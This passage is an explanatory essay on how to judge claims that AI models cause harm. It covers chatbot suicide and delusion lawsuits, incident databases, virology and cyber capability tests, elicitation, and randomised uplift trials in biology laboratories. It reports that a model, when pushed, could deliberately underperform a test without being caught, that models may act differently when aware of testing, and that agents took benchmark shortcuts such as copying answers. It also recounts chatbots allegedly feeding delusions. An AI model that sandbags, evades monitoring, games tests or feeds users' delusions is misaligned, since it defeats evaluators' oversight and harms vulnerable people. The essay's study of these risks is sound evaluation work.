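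### Lawsuits over delusion and suicide

A model's contribution is even harder to establish when the harm depends on someone's state of mind. Lawsuits brought against OpenAI in 2026 allege that ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions, and that it assisted suicides or failed to discourage them. A legal complaint gives one side's account and is written to win the case. Chat logs are often better evidence because they preserve exactly what the chatbot wrote and when.

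No one can tell from the logs what the person would have done without the chatbot. Someone in crisis may already have been ill or isolated. A growing delusion may also lead a person to talk to a chatbot more, in which case heavy use and illness would go together even if the chatbot did nothing to cause the illness.

Reported cases are harder to interpret when a chatbot has many users. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot, and that people like them die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 each year. Then 50,000 users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it about how they felt. If the chatbot raised the rate by 2%, it would cause 1,000 extra deaths a year, which would be very hard to detect among the other 50,000. If it lowered the rate by 2%, it would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, none of which would lead to a lawsuit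 or a news story. The reported cases could look much the same whether the chatbot raised the rate or lowered it.

A particular family's claim may still be right. A log of a chatbot persuading someone not to confide in their relatives is evidence about that person's case, whatever effect the chatbot has on everyone else. But a court ruling on a company's liability does not establish how many deaths its product causes, and companies settle lawsuits for reasons unrelated to causation. Estimating the overall effect would require comparing similar people with different access to chatbots, or comparing periods before and after a developer changed how its model responds to people in distress.

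The lawsuits are also valuable because they drew attention to a harm that few capability arguments had named. Those arguments are usually about an attacker using a model's technical skill. A chatbot can feed a delusion without an attacker or expert knowledge if it is available at all hours and agrees too readily.

A few people had anticipated this. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that brief exposure to such a program could induce delusional thinking in quite normal people. But tests of a model's virology or hacking skills would never have revealed the problem, and it has no obvious place in the framework by Kapoor and colleagues, which starts with identifying who would misuse a model. Case reports can therefore be worth reading even when they cannot establish causation, because they suggest which claims to test next.

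### Why counting cases is misleading

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. In an experiment they published in 1973, participants heard a list of names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Most participants thought the sex with the famous names was the larger group.

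The story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA is easy to remember, like a famous name, so one staged test from 2023 can leave people with the impression that models deceive strangers all the time. Less memorable harms can seem rarer than they are. Few people will remember a scam email that AI made slightly more convincing, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Incident databases are meant to keep records of reported harm so that people don't have to rely on memory. The AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020, accepts reports from the public. Editors review them and group all reports about the same event into one incident, so a widely covered event is counted only once. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. Its software scans news articles from around the world, picks out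 those that appear to describe harm from AI and groups them by event. The monitor also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm, so its total is not a count of people harmed.

Both collections depend heavily on the news. Journalists are more likely to cover an event if it is dramatic, involves a famous product or happens somewhere with a large press. They seldom hear about a failure that a company fixes quietly, which is one reason an empty category in a database is weak evidence of safety. False stories can also get in. An editor who recorded the drone simulation on the day the story spread would have had to correct the entry soon after.

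Trends are especially hard to interpret. If journalists cover 1 in 100 incidents one year and 2 in 100 the next, the count doubles even if the amount of harm stays the same. Growing interest in AI could easily cause this, as could a change in the software that sorts the articles. Counts from security companies don't depend on journalists but have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues warn that incident reports and threat intelligence are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, because something unrelated may have caused it. The same caution applies to the rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026.

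Regulators can calculate an accident rate for airlines because airlines are legally required to report accidents and regulators know how many flights took off. Calculating a rate of harm for AI would require similar data. The closest equivalent to the number of flights is developers' records of how many people use a model and for what. Without those records, the databases are useful for finding out what kinds of harm have occurred and for tracing the original reports, but they can't be used to estimate how likely any of those harms is.

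## What a capability test shows about harm

Developers can run a capability test before they release a model, whereas case reports become available only after something has gone wrong. They can also repeat the test on the next model to see what has changed. In biology, many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed eight AI companies and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

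### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that also tests new models for developers before release. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. Most are about working out why an experiment failed, and many include images. The designers chose methods that could be used for either medicine or weapons, but left out openly hazardous material. They also tried to write questions whose answers couldn't be found online.

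A model has to select every correct answer to a question, so a partly correct response earns nothing. This makes lucky guesses rare, but it also makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose each question lists five statements. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get all five right on only 24% of questions, while someone who is right 90% of the time will score 59%. A large gap in scores can therefore come from a smaller gap in judgement.

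The human baseline comes from about three dozen expert virologists. Each answered only questions in their own areas of expertise and could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. eWeek reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, beating 94% of the experts (about 34 people). Because each expert took only part of the test, an individual's score can depend heavily on a few questions. On another SecureBio test, the only expert who outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered two questions in their field.

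Scores have risen since then. GPT-5.5 scored 52% in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the virology test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that model, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June. In September, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored 58%. The older Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%. Their order was reversed on an earlier version of Anthropic's testing software, where Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, so a difference of a few points is very weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

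### Comparing the claim with the test

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, recommends asking what someone is claiming based on a test result, what the test measured, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. The brief concludes that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The score is weaker evidence about other sciences, and it does not establish that the model reasons like a graduate student in general.

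People could use o3's virology result to support any of these claims:

- o3 answers difficult written questions about virology experiments better than most virologists.
- o3 can fix failed virology experiments as well as an expert can.
- o3 gives expert virology skills to anyone who uses it.

In each test, the model received a written question, sometimes with a picture, and chose from prewritten answers.

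That matches the first claim well. The questions are hard and relevant, and the human scores come from people working in their own specialities. The exact figure of 94% is uncertain because few experts took the test, but o3 scored about twice their average.

The second claim is about success in a laboratory. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend checking whether a test's scores agree with an established measure of the ability in question. For this claim, the natural check is whether people who score higher also rescue more experiments. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because the experts, who do virology for a living, averaged only 22% on questions in their own fields. The test must therefore miss much of what makes them good at their jobs. In a laboratory, they can look at the cells again, repeat a step or ask a colleague.

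The multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain much of the models' success, even though choosing an answer from a list may be easier than thinking of one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a SecureBio test of rare specialist knowledge in which models write their own answers, and no expert scored higher.

The third claim resembles the title of AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The article argues that the virology test appears to address a doubt about earlier tests, which covered mostly theory. Ho and Berg also consider it much more informative than the other common biology benchmarks. But the claim is about what users will be able to do, and o3 took the test alone. Novices with a model's help have scored much lower than the latest models.

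Claims that a model is safe need the same check. "This model scored badly on the virology test, so it is safe to release" is a claim about every kind of harm, based on a test of one skill.

### Why a low score is better evidence than a high one

Ho and Berg argue that poor performance on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, while good performance is highly ambiguous. This is because the tests cover only part of what an attacker needs. If a model cannot diagnose a failed experiment that an expert has described clearly, it is unlikely to do so for a novice who describes it badly. Even if the model can diagnose the problem, the novice still has to obtain the materials and do the work.

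Failing a capability test can change an estimate of risk more than passing it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could give a novice serious help, and that 95% of models that could give such help would pass a certain test, but so would 60% of models that could not. If the new model fails, the chance drops from 20% to 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 28%.

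As models improve, more of them pass the test, including more of those that could not help a novice. If 95% of the models that could not help also passed, the chance that a model could help would stay at 20% whether it passed or failed.

Developers of frontier models can no longer expect the virology test to provide reassurance. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%, and Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times that. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, had already passed the expert average in 2025. Harder tests can restore some reassurance, but models have already passed the experts on World-Class Bio too, which was meant to cover knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

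A developer can lose this reassurance without having proof that its model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, although they did not think existing tests provided strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. These views are compatible because taking a precaution requires less evidence than concluding that a model is dangerous. More than a year later, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the same threshold.

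Poor performance can still help rule out more demanding claims. Anthropic also considers whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, partly because the model rarely produced new ideas and made mistakes that only experts would catch. But much of this testing used an earlier version without trained refusals, and Anthropic suspects these weaknesses were worse in that version. It says this modestly reduces its confidence.

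### What makes scores too low

A low score is reassuring only if the testers came close to getting the model's best performance. Their efforts to do so, through prompts, tools and training, are called elicitation, and they can greatly change the result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on rerunning the code behind published research. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work) and 95% with another, at the same reasoning setting.

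Giving every model the same scaffold doesn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task with the scaffold that held GPT-5.4 to 51%, so someone who used only that scaffold would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was far less capable. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes a similar case. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with the standard software, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

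Sometimes the model stops too early. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on weakened versions of AES, a widely used encryption method. At first the model reported nothing easy to find. The researcher told it that models tend to assume such problems are impossible, and kept urging it to look for something new. It eventually found an attack at least 200 times faster than the previous best of its kind. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, the result would have looked like good evidence that the model lacked the ability.

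How much elicitation a test needs depends on the harm claim. A novice may use a chatbot badly, while a skilled group may build better software around a model than the testers did. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had the expertise to attempt this. OpenAI runs its capability tests at the highest reasoning effort to estimate an upper bound, but the estimate depends on the testers' methods and could be too low if somebody later finds a better method.

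Refusals also lower scores when they are counted as wrong answers, which makes models look less knowledgeable than they are. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about particularly dangerous human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Excluding the refused questions can also skew the score, because the remaining ones may be easier or harder than average. Refusals are evidence about a model's safeguards, which matter a great deal for a product the developer controls but much less for an open-weight model.

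Developers can avoid this problem by testing a version of the model without trained refusals, but outsiders often have no access to one. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers found that Fable 5 refused some of their prompts and that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered others. An evaluator who missed the switch would have recorded Opus 4.8's mistakes as Fable 5's.

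A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this awareness among the limits on what its tests of the model's behaviour can show. OpenAI also found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught. It would take a different kind of test to show whether Astra does this unprompted. Still, a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than it used to be, even when nothing in the record looks suspicious.

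### What makes scores too high

A model can score highly on a test without having the skill being tested if the answers have leaked into its training data. Keeping the questions private helps prevent this. For two of its biology tests, Anthropic used genetic and protein sequences that Dyno Therapeutics had never published, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

Models can also find shortcuts. Nadgir and colleagues examined the records of successful agents and found that agents could solve 20 of the benchmark's 45 tasks with a shortcut, such as copying the answer from an existing file. They also found 15 errors, including incorrect official answers, which can make a capable model look less capable than it is. Many of these problems had been hard to notice while agents were too weak to reach them.

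The high scores largely held up after the corrections. On the repaired benchmark, the best agent solved every task and the next four each solved 97.4%. The best agents also did very well on 19 further tasks, most from fields the original benchmark did not cover. Finding flaws in a test is a good reason to repair it and run it again, but the ability it was meant to measure may still be real.

The most important problem for harm claims is that test questions may be easier than the work they stand for. In one common biology test, models must find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Automatic scoring can also be wrong. Anthropic plans to stop using a test of DNA design partly because its scoring can accept designs that would not work in a laboratory. It can also reject designs that might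 work, so it is unclear whether the scores are too high or too low.

Outsiders can look for these problems only if developers describe their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected decisions. Ho and Berg found that companies described most of their unpublished biology tests too briefly for anyone to interpret the results. Some secrecy is reasonable because details could help an attacker, but companies also left out harmless facts, such as the highest possible score.

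### The distance from the test to the harm

Even an accurate score has to be connected to a harm, which is much easier in some fields than others. In cybersecurity, a test can require the model to break into a computer system, and the same actions would be a crime if the system belonged to a hospital.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the difficulty of each task by how long it would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that each model could complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

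In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or increased almost sixfold each year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. The test had no harder tasks, so the models had reached the limit of what it could measure.

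The exact rate is uncertain because few tasks are that long and because experts differ in how quickly they work. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which lowered the scores. It kept the limit to compare models over time, and because without it the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a length. So these figures probably understate what an attacker with a larger budget could get from the same models.

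AISI also runs longer exercises on simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. These exercises are closer to a real attack than a quiz is, but the models started with access to the network and nobody was defending it. A real attacker also has to get in, avoid being noticed and do something harmful with the access. Some later evidence suggests defences do not always make much difference. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

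Anthropic's attack on HAWK is even easier to check. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a website or message is genuine. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Recovering the secret key for a small version of HAWK had been expected to take about 2<sup>64</sup> operations. The new attack needs about 2<sup>38</sup>, or 67 million times fewer.

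Outsiders can test the attack themselves by creating a key, running the attack and seeing whether it recovers the key. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). The cost and the amount of human help are harder to verify. Anthropic describes the researcher's role as mostly project management and says the researcher was not an expert in the relevant mathematics, but outsiders have to rely on its account.

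Some results about computers are harder to check. The attack on the weakened version of AES is far too slow for anyone to run, so people had to check the reasoning instead. Mythos Preview found the attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

The HAWK attack also harmed no one. HAWK was not in use, and its larger versions remain impractical to attack. The result shows that a model can find a serious flaw that experts had missed, which is the difficult step in this kind of attack. The flaw could have caused harm only if people had been relying on a version of HAWK weak enough to break.

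In biology, turning a model's knowledge into harm also takes materials and manual work. Ho and Berg cite virologists who consider the necessary laboratories expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention, but they also note the reply that many people already have access to such laboratories. Those people face fewer obstacles, so a high score on the virology test is more worrying when the claim of harm involves a trained virologist than when it involves a novice. Automation could also reduce the manual work. One of SecureBio's tests already has models write instructions for a liquid-handling robot.

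The difference affects attempts to set safety limits. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert test results into expected harm. They built a rough model for cyberattacks, using AISI's 32-step exercise as evidence of what models can do, but had to choose many of the other figures themselves. They concluded that the evidence for biology was too thin to support any number.

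Some of the missing evidence may never become available. Hindustan Times reports that making parts of a biological weapon to measure how much a model helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Microsoft researchers faced a similar limit when they used AI to design 76,000 altered DNA sequences for dangerous pathogens to test DNA suppliers' screening. They never made any of the sequences to find out whether they would work, because they had been warned that doing so might look like developing a weapon.

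## Measuring in trials how much a model helps people

A capability test doesn't measure how much a model helps the person using it. To measure that, researchers can give the model to some people and not to others, set both groups the same task and compare the results. In a randomised controlled trial, they choose at random who gets the model. The two groups should then be about equally talented and motivated, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

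Researchers usually call the difference uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) does not use it as a main term because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always support. A model that confidently gives wrong advice can leave people worse off than a search engine would.

### Choices that shape the result

"Novice" means different things in different trials. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, and half of their recruits came from biology-related fields, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave their written tests to people from fields such as English and philosophy. The laboratory novices who took a standard reasoning test at the end of the trial averaged about 115, higher than roughly five in six people.

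The control group sets the baseline, so researchers have to decide what "internet only" includes. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search results, email and messaging. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them. These rules isolate the effect of the model, but a real attacker could ask a stranger for help under some pretext. Someone who can get good advice from people has less to gain from a model, so in this respect the trial may overstate how much models add.

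Choosing the main outcome in advance matters because a trial can measure many things. Suppose a model makes no difference and researchers test five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is then 23%.

The best main outcome for a trial testing a harm claim is one close to the harm, but few participants may achieve it, and rare successes are hard to compare between groups. Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three of their core tasks as the main outcome, because someone who fails any of them cannot make a virus.

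Gupta and colleagues, who tested a model for Amazon before its release, set a stricter rule for the attack plans that their 527 participants wrote. Besides being statistically significant, a gain had to cover at least 10% of the rating scale and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to improve a plan they had already written. This rule prevents false alarms but makes a real gain easier to miss. For at least one type of attack, the two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions.

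Participants know whether they have a chatbot, but a trial can hide this from the people who judge their work. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected samples marked with codes and mixed the groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. Machines then counted the cells and measured the other products. Hiding who had a chatbot matters even more when assessors have to use their judgement. In the Amazon trial, at least four experts rated each attack plan, and another expert joined if their scores differed widely.

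Hong and colleagues relaxed several success criteria during and after the trial, partly because the original ones were too hard to meet with the materials supplied. Because they did not yet know who belonged to which group, they could not have chosen the changes to favour one side.

The length of a trial can determine whether a model appears to make people faster or to let them do something they otherwise couldn't. In the laboratory trial, half of the people with models had succeeded at growing cells by about day 31, while half of those without models had succeeded by about day 45. If the trial had stopped after 40 days, most people with models would have succeeded and most people without them would have failed. By the end, more than half of each group had succeeded. This kind of help would mainly save time for an attacker with no deadline.

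Whether a trial should switch off a model's safeguards depends on whether the claim is about an open-weight model or a protected product. Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that detect risky requests. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, but 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. Amazon tested with and without safeguards. After finding a material gain for radiological attacks, it retrained the model and updated its filters, and a follow-up test no longer found such a gain.

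### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial for Active Site, a research non-profit, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups.

One group of 77 people could use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including those released during the trial. The other 76 people had only the internet. Participants worked alone. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included some irrelevant ones.

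The first task was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
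| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The main result, in the first row, is a difference of one person. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

The gap in growing cells came closest to statistical significance. If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of people with models would appear about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% against 63%, and significant. However, people may drop out because their work is going badly, so leaving them out can make the groups less comparable, and the researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks. Still, people with models also grew their cells sooner and in fewer attempts, so the models probably helped somewhat.

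Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. A group that gets more people past the first step will tend to stay ahead on the later ones.

To make better use of these partial results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models would make people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. That range runs from a moderate handicap to a large benefit, but they put the chance of a positive effect at 86%. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it carries less weight than the main result, and it has to generalise to new tasks from only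 five.

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to a post that one of its co-authors wrote for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. That is comparable to the cost of developing a major benchmark, which the post estimates at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Time was a bigger obstacle, because the trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and developers released four new frontier models while participants were in the laboratory.

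One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include the companies that made the models. Those companies would benefit if the trial found that their models add little risk. The funders also advised on parts of the design, but advance registration and blinded assessment left them little opportunity to influence the numbers.

### What the trial could have missed

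A null result is reassuring only if the trial would probably have found an effect large enough to matter. A trial's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. Forecasters also expected far more people to succeed than actually did.

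Because so few people finished, the trial's statistical power was much lower than planned. With five successes in the internet group, the difference would have been significant only if at least 13 of the 77 people with models had succeeded. A calculation separate from the one Hong and colleagues published shows what the trial could detect, using its group sizes and statistical test and assuming that 6.6% of people succeed without models.

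If models had doubled the true success rate to 13%, the trial would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it. The chance would have been about 75% if they had raised the rate to 20%, and just over 80% at 22%. Hong and colleagues' own estimates are slightly higher, with 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling.

The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models would let 20% of such novices finish within eight weeks, but poor evidence against a doubling of the share who finish. Detecting a doubling four times out of five would take roughly 280 people in each group, almost four times as many as the trial had.

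An easier task might not solve the problem. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a group that already does well has little room to improve. If nobody in Active Site's internet group had succeeded, five successes among the people with models would have been enough for a significant result. A very hard task is therefore a good test of whether a model makes the nearly impossible achievable, but not of whether it doubles a small chance of success, which could matter more if many people try.

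In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. An expert had helped people who got stuck, so the later totals do not measure what they could do alone.

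If o1 made no difference, a first-round result at least this favourable would still occur about 26% of the time. The researchers conclude that such studies should focus on how models help rather than on statistical significance. This makes sense for a pilot. In an earlier version of their pilot, for example, they found that a model kept telling people to press red buttons on machines that had none. But a decision about releasing a model may depend on how large its effect is, and ten people are too few to measure that.

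### How much wrong advice explains

Assembling DNA was the only task at which people with models did worse. The task begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, which requires no laboratory work. A language model should have been useful for this step, and in the first analysis it appeared to be. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of these requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the laboratory work.

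Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, checked this against the participants' notebooks and published their findings in November 2026. Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, and had then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 33 people used the right pieces, but four of them used an unsuitable method, so only 29 could have succeeded. Of those 29, 12 did. Counting only these 29 people raises the success rate for the laboratory work from 21% to 41%.

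The models' bad advice probably led to many of these wrong choices. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

It is hard to tell how much of the null result this explains, because the new count covers only one task and only the people with models. The internet group may have chosen the wrong pieces just as often, in which case poor choices would have held both groups back. Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 17 still failed. Those 29 may also have been better than the others at laboratory work, so 41% could be too high for the group as a whole.

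If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the internet group. At this rough upper limit, better advice could have turned the models' small disadvantage on this task into a clear advantage. Better advice would have had less effect on the main result, because participants also had to produce the virus, which only 18% of the people with models managed.

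The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested avoid several of the earlier models' mistakes. They also handle badly written questions much better, which matters for novices, who may not know what information to include.

### Whether hands-on skill is the barrier

A lack of practical skill may still keep most novices from making a virus. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making one is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

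Jia and colleagues distinguish basic techniques from expert judgement. They estimate that it takes weeks to learn the techniques without supervision, and weeks to months to carry out a whole procedure reliably. These estimates draw on their own laboratory experience, so the trial is a useful check.

Its results partly support both sides. The internet group's success at growing cells fits the estimate for basic techniques. But even with models, fewer than one in five people produced the virus.

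That low figure reflects limited time as well as practical difficulty. Participants could attempt to produce the virus only after making progress with the cells, so slow learners had less time for it. The RNA task did not open until the 23rd of the 39 sessions. Success rates might have been higher in a longer trial, even if participants had the same advice and ability.

Wrong advice and missing skill are also hard to separate as causes of failure, because an experienced biologist might have caught the models' mistakes. Some tacit knowledge may therefore matter only while models make such mistakes. As their advice improves, novices will need less judgement to use it, but they will still need steady hands and enough practice.

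The results could also be different for teams. Jia and colleagues describe communal tacit knowledge, which a group builds up by working together. The trial could not test it, because everyone worked alone. A group whose members share their skills may need less help from a model, or may be better at spotting its mistakes.

### Why models seem more helpful on a screen

Novices gained much more in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The reported fourfold gain is an odds ratio of 4.16, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

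The study also collected many answers to its written tests from only ten people, which limits what it shows about how other people would do. The ten participants switched between having models and having only the internet from one task to the next. Another 47 people, who could already program, worked on the longer coding problems.

Still, the gain was large and appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks. One reason is that a person taking a test can copy the model's answer, and if it is right, the work is finished. In a laboratory, a person with a correct answer still has to carry it out, and an error at any step can ruin the result.

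The internet was also less useful on the virology test because its questions are meant to be hard to look up. Novices without models scored 5%, compared with 28% for those with them. In the laboratory, people could find videos of many basic techniques, and 55% of the internet group grew cells successfully. Models therefore had far more room to improve on a search engine in the written test. Applying either result to a harm claim requires knowing whether the main obstacle is a well-documented procedure or a problem that no website explains.

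The one set of tasks on which models did not help supports this explanation. Participants working on a virology design problem received a published paper describing the underlying method. The internet group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search for information, where models would have helped most. The comparison has other flaws, though, including model refusals and a missing part of the instructions.

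Results also differ between trials done on a screen. The Amazon trial, in which participants only wrote plans, found no material gain in biology. The plans had to cover everything from obtaining materials to avoiding the police, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked narrower questions with definite answers. The Amazon trial's strict rule for what counted as a gain may also explain some of the difference. Experts estimated that the model-assisted biological plans had, on average, about a 7% chance of ending in the release of a weapon, but nobody could carry out the plans to test this estimate.

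People can fail to benefit from a capable model even when the task requires no laboratory work or specialist planning. In a trial of medical advice by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, nearly 1,300 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than a control group using their usual methods. Participants often left out important details, and the models gave them a mix of good and bad suggestions to choose from.

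The Oxford models were older than the best models in the laboratory trial, so the gap between models' knowledge and what novices achieve with it may have changed in size. But the result shows that the difficulty of physical work doesn't fully explain the gap, because some of the models' ability is lost in their conversations with users.

There were signs of this in the laboratory too. Two in five people with models never uploaded a picture, although one might have helped a model diagnose a problem with their cells. Using the models more would probably not have fixed this, since people who used them heavily or uploaded more pictures were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. During the trial, people with models came to think that the models helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

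### What experts gain

Experts can describe a problem precisely and recognise a bad answer, so they should be able to use more of a model's ability. But they also know more to begin with. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than entirely new basic skills.

The first trials to include experts found little benefit from the models. In 2024, RAND published a study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without models from the summer of 2023. The study found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, as Gupta and colleagues recount. OpenAI's study from the same year tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.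 These studies are useful for the history of the method, but we can learn very little from them about current models, which are far more capable.

Developers have since found larger gains. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored an average of 64% on a written virology exercise with a model and 37% with only the internet. The difference was significant, but even the best plans had flaws that kept them from being fully workable. In an earlier Anthropic trial, experts scored almost twice as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as without it.

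These results show why it matters whether someone reports a gain as a ratio or as a difference. The experts' scores rose by a factor of about 1.7, half the factor for novices' accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' study. But the experts gained 27 percentage points and the novices only about 12. The comparison is rough because the two exercises were different, but it illustrates how novices can improve more in relative terms while experts end up much closer to a working plan.

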